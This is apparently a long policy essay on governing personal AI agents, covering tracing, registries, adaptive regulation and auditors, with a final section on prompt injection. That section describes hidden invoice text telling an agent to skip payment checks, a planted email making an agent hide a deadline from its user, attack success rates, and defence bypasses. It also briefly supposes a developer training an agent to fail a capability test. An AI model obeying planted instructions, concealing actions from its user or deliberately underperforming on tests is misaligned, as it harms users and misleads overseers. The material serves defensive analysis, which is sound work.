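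Chocron and colleagues tested the method on conversations by drawing a few patterns at random from a set of 30. Suppose the investigator uses five and accepts any session that contains at least four. If each pattern appeared by chance in 10% of sessions, independently of the others, about 1 in 2,200 innocent sessions would match. Among 10,000 sessions in the period, that would be about five false matches alongside the real one, few enough for a person to check. The criminal would have to remove 27 of the 30 patterns to be certain of escaping, and an agent that lost that much of the conversation would struggle to run a scam. Chocron and colleagues report that the method identified sessions reliably and held up against deliberate evasion.

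In the harassment case, the employer could put a marker in its reply to a letter, but this works only if the agent reads replies. The method also needs companies to keep logs of what users' agents read. A provider that uses the confidential computing Buterin recommends, and keeps no record, would have no logs to search. The method also can't trace agents whose owners run the model on their own equipment, though Chocron and colleagues argue that even sophisticated attackers often rely on hosted models. For example, one person used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. For agents that run entirely on a criminal's own machine, Chan and colleagues offer only incident reports from the people who encounter them.

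### Registries that cannot yet carry the weight

People also need a trustworthy place to check an agent's credential. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that agents do business through a new kind of legal entity, the A-corp, whose ownership people could trace in a registry. A seller's software would check the agent's signature there in an estimated 100 to 300 milliseconds. Web browsers already verify sites in a similar way, so speed is unlikely to be the obstacle.

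Accuracy and security are bigger problems. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) examines the institutions around OpenClaw. Moltbook, a social network for agents, had more than 770,000 registered agents, of which about 12% were active during one study. A breach there exposed 1.5 million agent access tokens. Anyone who holds such a token can act as the agent, so an agent's registration was weak evidence of who had done what. Ruan works for a foundation that builds infrastructure for agents, but the evidence of the breach doesn't depend on his theory of governance.

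Reputation scores and certificates have a poor precedent too. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One researcher found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. *Toward Web 4.0* also describes an experiment in which agents that were supposed to authenticate each other sometimes agreed to skip the step. Ordinary software should do the checking, as it does in the Leeds example, so that an agent can't persuade the checker to let it through.

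### A trial of tracing and anonymity together

An experiment could settle part of the dispute between supporters and critics of traceability. Researchers could run a marketplace for six months in which volunteers' agents trade using credentials that hide their owners' names but can be traced to them. A test team would commit 300 staged frauds, some through paid stand-ins. The researchers would count how many traces led to the right person and how many stopped at a stand-in, and measure how long each trace took.

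Meanwhile, a second team would try to identify innocent owners. Its members would pose as sellers who pool their records, dishonest staff at the identity provider, and officials with invalid orders. If the team made 300 attempts and all failed, the true success rate would probably be below 1% (three divided by the number of attempts). That limit is still too high for a system with millions of users, so the team would also need to run many more automated attacks. Half the volunteers should use agents without tracing, so that researchers can see whether tracing makes people avoid sensitive errands.

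Tracing and anonymity would have coexisted in the trial if most of the staged frauds led to the responsible person, the second team named nobody, and the two groups used their agents in much the same way. He and colleagues have promised to publish comparable figures from China, including the amount of misuse and the number of traces, where the government permits it. They warn that zero traces could mean either that tracing deterred misuse or that few people used the agents, an ambiguity that staged frauds would remove. A trial can't predict what a later government will do with the power to trace, so He and colleagues also want the legal authority for tracing to expire unless lawmakers renew it.

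## The case for political institutions that can revise their rules quickly

Supporters of adaptive regulation would give most AI rules an expiry date, as He and colleagues propose for tracing, or at least a built-in review. They think no fixed rule can fit a technology that changes within months, so governments have to change how they make rules.

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, gives two reasons why ordinary lawmaking falls behind AI. Governments have long moved more slowly than industry, which scholars call the pacing problem, and most knowledge about the leading AI models stays inside the companies that build them. A regulator can test a car by buying one and crashing it, but it can't rebuild a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Hadfield therefore rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's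 view that AI is a normal technology. She wants more attention to "legal infrastructure", meaning the institutions and processes that produce rules.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds a similar mismatch in the European Union's AI Act, which assumes that each model or system has identifiable risks and that particular companies are responsible for them. A personal agent is hard to classify because it may book a train and then argue with a landlord. Several companies and the user may share responsibility for its mistakes. The authorities also have too little capacity to monitor what agents do.

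### Four abilities

A political system can adapt to personal agents if it can do four things:

- notice what agents do and whom they harm, without relying only on what companies disclose;
- decide on a response while it can still help;
- correct a rule that turns out to be wrong, if necessary by repealing it;
- stay legitimate, so that even people who opposed a rule accept the process behind it and can challenge the result.

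Governments can already decide quickly when they want to. In mid-2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two most capable models. Within hours the company had disabled both models for every customer, according to Weyl, Evans and White in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. The shutdown affected far more people than the order covered, and a fast decision does not by itself give customers who lose access a way to object.

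### Rules that end or come up for review

An expiry clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators vote to keep it. A review clause only requires someone to examine the rule, which stays in force if nobody acts.

An expiry clause in the USA PATRIOT Act led Congress to limit a surveillance power, but only after legislators and voters learned from a leak how the government was using it. Congress passed the act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and put an end date on some of its surveillance powers. The government used one of these powers to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress renewed it several times while the programme was secret. Edward Snowden, a government contractor, exposed the programme in 2013. The next end date, in June 2015, forced a vote, and Congress stopped the bulk collection. The power lapsed in 2020, when the two chambers failed to agree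 on a renewal.

End dates also let legislators block a renewal to get something unrelated. Texas abolishes many state agencies on a fixed schedule unless the legislature renews them. In 2017 the lieutenant governor held back a renewal bill that covered the state medical board to force a special session on other matters, including which toilets transgender people could use.

According to the Governor of California (2025), California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to the law every year, based on technological developments, international standards and advice from interested groups. Legislators can ignore these recommendations, and it is too early to know whether they will.

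Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, apply expiry to the agent itself. In their mathematical model, an agent runs on chips that need a signed licence, and each licence lasts for one period. Before a renewal, people who benefit from the agent spend units of a special currency to keep it running, and people it harms spend units to stop it. The support on each side is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions:

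support = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Five supporters who give 4 units each count as (5 × 2)² = 100. One objector who gives 36 units counts as 36, so the agent runs, although the objector gave more than the five supporters combined. The formula favours many small contributors over one large one, so it also favours anyone who can pose as several people. If the objector split the same 36 units equally among nine false identities, they would count as 324. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system has already verified each person. They exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm, for which a certified safety limit overrides the vote. They also leave open how to stop an agent from manipulating the people who decide its future.

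### Rules that start at a threshold

Lawmakers can write a rule in advance and tie it to a measurement, so that it takes effect without another vote. Under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, for example, a company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations had to inform the government and share the results of its safety tests. Hadfield notes that the order did not specify which tests to run. President Trump repealed it in January 2025, after 15 months. Presidents can issue and repeal such orders without waiting for Congress.

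The threshold also measured the wrong thing. Training computation is easy to count, but Toner's argument implies that ever smaller models will match the abilities of the first model above the threshold. A rule based more closely on ability might require any agent that can complete half of a standard set of bank transfers without help to give users 24 hours to cancel a payment. But a developer could avoid this rule by training its agent to fail the test.

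Hadfield would use a threshold to help governments notice new capabilities. In 2023 she and two co-authors proposed a national register of the most advanced models, starting with any larger than OpenAI's GPT-4. Developers would confidentially tell the government a model's size, training data, safety tests and known risks. Businesses that buy access would have to check the register, so the government could stop sales of a dangerous model by suspending its entry. She would also register agents, so anyone with a legal claim would know whom to sue. According to Hadfield, China has registers for algorithms and chatbots, while the United States has none for AI.

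### Supervised trials of new products

Since 2016, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has run a "regulatory sandbox" in which companies test new financial products on a limited number of real customers for a limited time, under conditions set by the regulator. In 2017 the authority reported that about 90% of the firms that completed testing in the first group had moved towards a wider launch. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements later found that firms in the sandbox raised about 15% more capital than comparable firms outside it. These results show that the trials helped companies and investors, but not that they made customers safer.

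A trial of a personal agent could measure safety directly. Suppose 5,000 volunteers used a new agent for a month, with a £50 limit on payments and guaranteed compensation, while the regulator counted the private details it disclosed without approval. The regulator would probably find about five cases if one user in 1,000 suffered such a disclosure, and none if the rate were one in 100,000. Such a trial might have caught the fault that sent a stranger to Matt Robb's door, if that fault was common. It would not help with disasters that need millions of users before they occur once.

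### Private auditors under public goals

Hadfield's most ambitious proposal is a regulatory market, which she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. It would work in four steps:

1. The government sets an outcome, for example that chatbots must make false statements less often than a set rate.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which work out what a developer has to do to achieve that outcome.
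3. Every developer must choose one of them and follow its requirements.
4. The government checks results and suspends or cancels the licences of private regulators that fail.

Competition between regulators is meant to attract money and talent into methods for testing AI, which Hadfield says barely exist. It also makes the threat to cancel a regulator's licence believable, because developers could move to another regulator. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) sets out the proposal and contrasts it with the voluntary codes that Western democracies have mostly relied on.

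The nearest working example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American securities brokers and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve its rules. FINRA shows that a private body can exercise real power under public supervision, but it has no competitors, and Hadfield reports that some scholars think it now behaves like a government department.

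California has gone part of the way with two laws on AI auditors, which completed their passage on 9 September 2026, the day after Meta launched Muse. The first creates a category of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The second sets up a register of auditors (covered in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026).

| Question | Hadfield's regulatory market | California's 2026 laws |
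|---|---|---|
| Must developers hire an auditor? | Yes | No |
| Who sets the safety outcome? | Government | Nobody; a state agency sets criteria for auditors by 1 January 2028 |
| What happens to a bad auditor? | It loses its licence and its customers | It can lose its approved status, and from 2029 it can lose the registration it needs to sell certain audits |
| What does a developer gain from a good audit? | Good standing with the government | Evidence that a court may consider but need not accept |

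Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls SB 813 a "voluntary flexible framework". The bill was weakened before it became law. In the version discussed in *Private Governance*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, companies that met the standards would have received protection from liability. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a draft that required approved auditors to be able to judge whether a system substantially exceeded the legal minimum. The final law calls for expertise in assessing risks instead. The law is adaptive in the sense that the agency must review its criteria regularly, but those criteria may arrive almost 16 months after Muse did.

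Even a compulsory regulatory market would miss some agents. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which deals with the most advanced models, warns that the ability to develop AI spreads quickly to smaller actors that states struggle to observe. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home with an open-weight model has no reason to hire an auditor.

### Agents that bargain instead of rules that bind

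In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, proposes letting AI agents settle many conflicts that governments now handle with rules. He builds on economist Ronald Coase's argument that people could resolve such conflicts privately if bargaining cost little. Bargaining usually costs too much, so councils pass blunt bans. Krier expects a personal agent to know its user's preferences well enough to strike a deal in a split second, and he wants governance to move "from statute to thermostat".

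Suppose Anna wants to use her leaf blower at nine on Saturday morning, and raking instead would take time that she values at £12. Her neighbour Ben works nights and values a quiet morning at £20. If the law lets Anna make noise, Ben's agent can offer her £16 to rake, which leaves each of them £4 better off. If the law gives Ben a right to quiet, Anna's agent would have to offer him at least £20 for something worth £12 to her, so she rakes in this case too. The £16 deal creates £8 of value, so it is worth making only if the bargaining costs less than that, and agents could reduce that cost to almost nothing.

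But Ben pays £16 under one law and nothing under the other. Which of them holds the right is a political decision that someone has to make before the agents can start.

Money also distorts the result. If Ben can spare only £8, Anna's agent will turn him down, however tired he is. Krier proposes using prices for commercial matters, such as delivery routes, and equal votes for community values, such as the character of a neighbourhood. Political institutions would then have to decide which method applies to leaf blowers. A reader objected in a comment published by the Cosmos Institute that rich people would have better agents too, and might bribe the people who enforce the deals.

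Anna can also make threats. Once her agent learns that Ben will pay £16 for a quiet Saturday, it can announce that she plans to use the blower every Saturday. If she would otherwise have used it once a month, Ben pays £64 a month, and £48 of that is to prevent noise she never intended to make. Krier's safeguards deal with exaggerated prices. For example, a homeowner who claims that a house is worth $10 million to block a building project would have to pay tax on that value. The safeguards don't stop Anna, because she asks a reasonable price for cancelling plans she invented.

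Agents may also make deals that affect people who had no part in the negotiation. Suppose the two agents move the noise to two in the afternoon, when a toddler in the house on Anna's other side naps. His mother has no agent and never hears of the deal. The coalition Krier imagines, in which 10,000 residents' agents unite against a polluter within a nanosecond, would protect only people who have agents. India has seen this kind of exclusion on a large scale. Its digital identity and payment systems gave hundreds of millions of people access to banking, but Weyl and colleagues report that failed identity checks denied food rations and pensions to some of the most vulnerable.

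Krier also concedes that powerful people can't credibly promise not to exploit their position later. *The Coasean Singularity*, an economic analysis of agents in markets, adds that much depends on whether agents work across platforms or only within one. If Meta ran both Anna's agent and Ben's, it could decide which deals they saw. In a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) expresses a similar hope that agents will negotiate and verify agreements for their users. Such bargaining is still mostly a plan, and there are no results from any neighbourhood to judge it by.

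### Calls for wider reform

Weyl and colleagues call the larger task "reverse alignment". Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue goals that fit human values. Reverse alignment means redesigning institutions, norms, skills and governance so that a society can use those systems safely and share the benefits. They say this work receives a tiny fraction of what is spent on making AI more capable. They fear, among other things, that AI will make it cheaper for governments to monitor people, and that bureaucracies will centralise control unless rights of appeal improve at the same pace.

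The most relevant precedent Weyl and colleagues give is Taiwan. In 2014 protesters occupied the legislature for three weeks over a trade deal with China, and volunteer programmers helped to defuse the crisis. A consultation platform, vTaiwan, later used software called Pol.is, which groups people by opinion and looks for statements that opposing groups both support. The government went on to build such methods into a digital ministry. Taiwan's method helps make a proposal legitimate, because people who disagree can shape it before anyone votes on it. But the reforms that accompanied industrialisation and electrification took decades, as Weyl and colleagues acknowledge, so those reforms are better evidence that societies can adapt than that they can do so within months.

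*Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* reports a 2026 survey of 386 experts by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. Of these, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key social systems within ten years. Asked about a future with much more advanced AI, 56% expected it to influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions, and 45% thought people would have little or no resilience to such change. More than 200 wrote essays, and many wanted institutions to lead the response, with independent audits before release, clear liability and a right to contest decisions made by AI. Marc Rotenberg, who directs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argued that individuals cannot find errors in complex systems alone and need help from courts, regulators and ombudspersons.

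The respondents were not a random sample of experts or of the public, and people already worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. The percentages describe the opinions of those 386 people and are not evidence that the reforms would work.

### What slowness protects

Consultation periods, repeated votes and court challenges give small groups time to learn about a proposal and oppose it. A fast process favours people who already follow the issue, and AI companies can pay staff to do so. The PATRIOT Act took 45 days to pass, but the bulk collection of phone records that grew out of it continued until 2015.

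Requiring a legislature to approve emergency rules within a short deadline is a weak safeguard. During the Covid pandemic, British ministers could impose restrictions at once and ask Parliament to approve them within weeks. Parliament approved the rules it voted on, sometimes after ministers had already replaced them.

Supporters of adaptive regulation can reply that when lawmaking is slow, companies set the rules in the meantime, as Meta did when it decided what "always allow" meant while legislators deliberated. They can also propose fast rule changes only for limited purposes. For example, a regulator could restrict one function of an agent for 90 days, but only the full legislature could extend the restriction or remove anyone's legal protection. Anyone affected would need a quick appeal, which courts may not have time for if they are busy with agents' filings. The legal institute LawAI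 uses "radical optionality" to describe policies that preserve flexibility while the course of AI is uncertain. A short, narrow and reversible restriction fits that description better than a broad permanent law.

### Capture by those who attend every review

Each revision is another chance to lobby. If a rule is reviewed every year, a large company can attend all ten reviews in a decade, while a charity for harassment victims may manage two. Protections can also shrink as a bill moves through the legislature. An earlier version of California's AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, though it also prohibits relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) goes further and argues that companies that build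 agents should not own or operate the legal infrastructure that governs them.

Hadfield accepts that private regulators will want to please customers. She replies that public regulators have their own weaknesses, including campaign money, the prospect of industry jobs and a lack of expertise, and that a private regulator would lose all its business if it lost its licence. She concludes that regulatory capture is probably no more likely under her system and may well be less likely. She argues from incentives and offers no data from a working market. She also has ties to both sides of the proposed market. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an organisation that promotes private AI governance, as the source of the bill. Hadfield's CV (2026) lists her as a senior advisor to Fathom and a part-time visiting researcher at Google.

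Her reply depends on whether the government can see results, which is easier for some harms than others. If the goal is that agents disclose a home address in fewer than one errand in 1,000, a regulator can run 10,000 test errands. An agent that meets the goal should disclose the address fewer than about ten times, and one that leaks it in 1% of errands should do so about 100 times. The regulator would soon know which private auditor had approved the leaking agent. If the goal is that no model helps anyone build a biological weapon, the first clear sign of a bad auditor might be an epidemic. Regulatory markets therefore suit the everyday failures of personal agents better than catastrophic risks.

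### Who pays the auditor

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies were private competitors, and the issuers of the securities they rated paid them. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating. Competition made this worse because an issuer that disliked one agency's rating could go to another.

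In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in which they randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and their factories cut pollution.

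Regulators could use the same method for personal agents, but developers would no longer choose their auditor, which would weaken the kind of competition Hadfield proposes. California's SB 813 forbids fees that depend on the result of an assessment, but it lets the assessed company pay the auditor directly and has no provision for random assignment or repeat tests.

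## Can a personal agent be protected against manipulation?

People who want capable agents to be widely available need those agents to take orders only from their owners. A loyal agent is little use if a stranger's email can steer it, and the signed delegation in the Leeds example would prove little if a web page had chosen the purchase. Prompt injection is therefore a problem for all five views. It became much harder for attackers in 2026, but it still works. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that nobody may ever solve it fully, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

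### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives a single stream of text. The developer's rules come first, then the user's request, then whatever the agent's tools return, such as an email or a web page. Developers put markers between these parts, and the model has learned to respect them, but nothing forces it to. The model can't distinguish an instruction that the developer wrote from one that arrived inside a document (Microsoft, 2026).

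Cloudsine's invoice test is a simple case. An agent that pays invoices normally extracts the payee's name, account number and amount, checks whether the payment looks legitimate, and then pays. The hidden white text was part of the invoice, so it was already in the agent's input when the agent reached its checks. Cloudsine's Heng Chuansong told CNA that such text can contain instructions to skip those checks. A human clerk can also fall for a forged invoice, but would find it odd for an invoice to contain instructions on how to check it.

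Programmers have solved a similar problem with databases. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* describes how early websites built database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor could type part of a command and the database would run it. The solution was to write the command in advance and leave blanks for the visitor's text, which the database treats only as data. A language model cannot separate commands from data this way, because it interprets every word it receives.

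Developers can tell the model to ignore instructions it finds in documents. But GitHub Next's *Canary* points out that the model receives this warning in the same stream of text as the attack. The model may lose track of the warning during a long task, or give more weight to newer or more persuasive text.

### Training the model to resist

Companies first try to protect the model itself. They attack it, collect the cases in which it obeyed the wrong text, and train it to keep to the user's request. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a language model that OpenAI trained through self-play to carry out such attacks, because human testers could not find weaknesses fast enough. This training inconveniences the user little, but a model trained to distrust documents may also ignore a supplier's genuine notice of a new bank account. Training against attacks also doesn't correct poor judgement, which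 led Muse to give out Matt Robb's address with no attacker involved.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition run by the security firm Gray Swan with several AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took a specific harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also hid it from the user in its final answer. In one scenario, a fake marketing email got the agent to mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

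Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that used tools such as shopping, finance and home-automation services (4.8%) than against coding agents (2.5%), which is worrying for personal agents. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of weaknesses to exploit. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

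The participants had an advantage over real criminals because they could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the participants' success rates an upper bound, but only for single-turn attacks. A criminal who can reply to the agent and adapt might do better.

The models on sale at the end of 2026 are newer. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, on a benchmark it had built with Gray Swan and the same two institutes. OpenAI published its own results for two models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) covers the first, and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) covers its successor. In December, Gray Swan started a public tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety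 Gaps Between AI Models* gives the tracker's best and worst scores, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds the figure for Kimi.

| Model | Who ran the test | Attacks allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Average over attacks through tools and outside content | 3.77% |
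| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | Attacks through outside content | 2.87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan | Up to 15 | 2.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan | Up to 15 | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan | Up to 15 | 94.3% |

This table doesn't provide a fair ranking of OpenAI against Anthropic, because the attacks differ. According to a comparison by VentureBeat, in the spring Anthropic published injection results for four kinds of agent, OpenAI for one and Google for none. Even a single model's score depends heavily on the test. Claude Opus 4.5 won the competition with an attack success rate of 0.5%. In another Gray Swan test, "very strong" attacks succeeded against it 4.7% of the time on a single try and 63% of the time when the attacker had 100 tries, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

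But the gap between the best and worst models is too large to be the result of one unusual test. Gray Swan found that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate, so a user who runs one at home to keep data from Meta or Google may end up with an agent that strangers can more easily hijack.

### A small failure rate and many messages

A personal agent might read 100 messages and web pages a day. Suppose one in 700 contains a well-made attack, which is about one a week. If each attack succeeds with probability p, and successes are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attacks is:

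1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table gives the chance that somebody hijacks the agent at least once in a year. The first two rates are for GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5 against one attack, and the third is a hypothetical rate a hundred times lower than Opus 5's.

| Attacks that reach the agent | p = 2.87% | p = 0.2% | p = 0.002% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a month | 29% | 2.4% | 0.02% |
| One a week | 78% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
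| One a day | over 99.9% | 52% | 0.7% |

The table probably overstates the risk to one user slightly, because real attacks are not fully independent. If they were, Opus 5's 0.2% failure rate per attack would give a 3.0% failure rate over 15 attacks, but Anthropic measured 2.0%. Nobody knows how many planted messages an ordinary inbox receives, and mail providers will catch some of them.

The problem gets worse as more people use agents. A criminal who emails the same attack to a million people whose agents fail 0.2% of the time gets control of about 2,000 agents, and sending another million emails costs almost nothing.

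### Filters

A filter is a separate program that reads incoming text before the agent does, or checks the agent's output. GitHub's Canary is a small filter, and the main agent starts work only on text that passes it. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes Muse's filter, a separate set of models that inspect the main model's inputs and outputs, partly to spot injection attempts.

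This causes false alarms for the user, such as when the filter holds back a genuine invoice. Microsoft adds that cleaning suspicious text loses information and that developers have to retune the filter as attackers adapt.

Safeguards against manipulation have had modest results. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through the screen, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without Anthropic's extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. When the same model wrote code in a restricted setting, it resisted all 200 attempts without any safeguards.

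Published results can also greatly understate how often defences fail. For *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), fourteen researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences and kept adjusting their attacks until they worked. Most defences failed more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most had found failure rates near zero. A test with a fixed list of attacks, like the 1,130 in Anthropic's benchmark, can miss such failures.

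*AI Personal Agents* (The Korea Daily, 2026) describes a test in which the agent Manus refused a malicious request in an email when Salt Security's researchers stated it plainly, but carried it out when they disguised it. The researchers obtained the test user's Gmail and Google Drive credentials. Disguise can also get a malicious request past a filter that looks for suspicious wording.

### Confirmation by the user

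An approval prompt gives the decision to someone who has not read the text planted to manipulate the agent. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta recommends human confirmation before irreversible actions even for Muse Wonder, which it calls its most aligned model.

An approval prompt helps only if it shows what is wrong. Suppose the hijacked invoice agent asks, "Pay £480 to Harlow Plumbing?" The name and amount are right but the account number is the thief's, so most people would approve. British banks already compare the name on a payment with the name on the receiving account, and a prompt that displayed the result would reveal the fraud.

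Many harmful acts never trigger a request for the user's approval. For example, an app wouldn't normally ask before an agent marks a deadline email as read. Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that allowed planted text to extract data without any action by the user.

Published attack rates mostly measure how models respond to attacks, and Meta's launch announcement for Muse gives no figure for how many bad actions users catch. A company could measure this cheaply by mixing staged hijacks into the approval requests that volunteers see and counting how many they approve, both in the first week and after three months, when the novelty has worn off.

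### Narrow permissions

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, receive text from strangers and communicate with the outside world. An agent with any two of these abilities is fairly safe, but if it has all three, an attacker can plant text that makes it leak the private data. Sophos, a security company, describes a broader version called the Rule of Two, under which an agent should do at most two of the following: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change things outside itself.

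The invoice agent does all three. It has to read invoices from strangers to do its job, and it has to see the account to check the balance and past payments. The most practical choice is to take away its power to pay, so that it prepares the transfer and the user sends it from the bank's own app. An attacker then can't move money directly through the agent, however many times they try. Training can't guarantee this. But the user still has to do the last step for every bill, and Sophos concedes that the abilities people want most tend to require all three.

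Access to email weakens even this protection. Banks and shops email one-time passcodes and reset links, so an agent that can only read mail may still be able to get into accounts that its user never connected.

### Isolation

Meta designed Muse on the assumption that attackers would sometimes succeed. According to Sheasha, the agent runs in a closed compartment inside its virtual machine, with the real passwords and the filter models outside the compartment. The agent cannot override Sentinel's checks on what it sends out. According to Meta (2026), Sentinel asks the user for permission when necessary.

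Isolation works well against a hijacked agent that tries to steal a password. It works less well against a wrong payment, because paying invoices is part of the agent's job. Sentinel would have to judge whether the user wanted this particular payment. The attack has already corrupted the agent's own judgement on that question, but Sentinel would at least judge it separately.

Meta offers up to $130,000 to anyone who shows a successful prompt injection that affects one user, and up to $300,000 for other valid reports. Outsiders have found plenty since the launch:

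- Tests before the launch had already found that injection occasionally got past the guardrails, according to Mathrubhumi (2026).
- In September, a researcher reported a flaw that could have exposed the emails and files on a user's virtual machine. Meta added a clearer safety warning to the app, according to The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*.
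- The security researcher Patrick Wardle found a flaw in the Mac app, which sits outside the isolated cloud machine. Malicious software on the Mac could use it to take over the user's Muse account, as Digital Trends' *Meta's Muse AI agent is a big hit* explains.
- In November, the firm NebuSec showed that a single malicious web page could get past both the compartment and Sentinel and reach private conversations and credentials, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*.

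Before NebuSec published its findings, Meta had repaired the flaws, and there was no evidence that criminals had used them. NebuSec also did not show that it could reach other users' machines, so the isolation between users held as far as anyone has tested. Most of the flaws were ordinary software bugs, which a company can fix for all users at once, but an update does not eliminate prompt injection.

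OpenClaw has far less separation by default, because it runs on the user's own machine, alongside the user's files. Researchers at Giskard showed that one malicious email could make an OpenClaw agent leak credentials and internal files, according to Brightwave, a company that runs its own agents. On 28 May 2026, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published an advisory on the risks of such agents, with OpenClaw as its main case (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyber Security Agency published advisory on cybersecurity risks of OpenClaw*, 2026). Its advice included minimal permissions, trusted add-ons only, human approval and regular updates (Digital Watch, *Singapore warns of cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents*).

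Another Singapore agency recommended giving agents separate accounts, rather than their owners' logins, and logging everything they do, according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore warns against unrestricted use of OpenClaw AI agents on sensitive systems* (2026). A careful OpenClaw user can therefore build something like Muse's compartment, but must do the work that Meta does for its customers.

### Separating instructions from data

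Some newer designs try to give agents the equivalent of the database's blanks. The best known is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). With the invoice, it would work like this:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that reads the invoice, extracts the payee, account number and amount, and makes the payment.
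2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and fills in those three values.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its source.
4. Before the payment, a rule checks the labels. Because the account number came from the invoice, the software pays only if the number matches a payee the user has already saved. Otherwise it asks the user.

The white text can still make the second model return the thief's account number, but it can't add a step to the program or remove the check, because the planning model never reads it and the check is not a language model. Microsoft's FIDES follows a related principle. It labels untrusted data and refuses sensitive actions prompted by that data, though it can ask for approval instead of refusing.

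CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of agent tests, while an undefended system solved 84%. That is a small loss in exchange for a guarantee about what planted text can do. Errands whose steps depend on what the agent reads, such as "do whatever the school's email asks", are harder. The planner can't write the program in advance, and the user would have to approve each step as it came. Somebody also has to write the rules, and rules that are too loose give no protection. The design also doesn't stop planted text from containing false information, so a fake review could still lead the user to a bad hotel.

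Dziemian and colleagues also call for defences of this kind. Attacks that beat the most robust model in their competition worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, which suggests that all these models share a weakness in how they follow instructions.

### Singapore's advice to users

On 6 November, shortly after Muse launched in Singapore, the country's Cyber Security Agency and two other government bodies issued a consumer advisory that included advice to keep agents away from sensitive accounts. The Straits Times' *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy* describes the advisory's five steps.

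- **Access:** connect only the accounts the agent needs, perhaps starting with a secondary email address.
- **Control:** give read-only rights where possible, and choose one-time approval over "always allow".
- **Data:** find out what the provider keeps, who receives it and whether it trains models on it.
- **Attackers:** watch the agent while it browses, and restrict who can give it instructions.
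- **Other people:** consider whether friends and colleagues would be comfortable with an agent reading what they sent.

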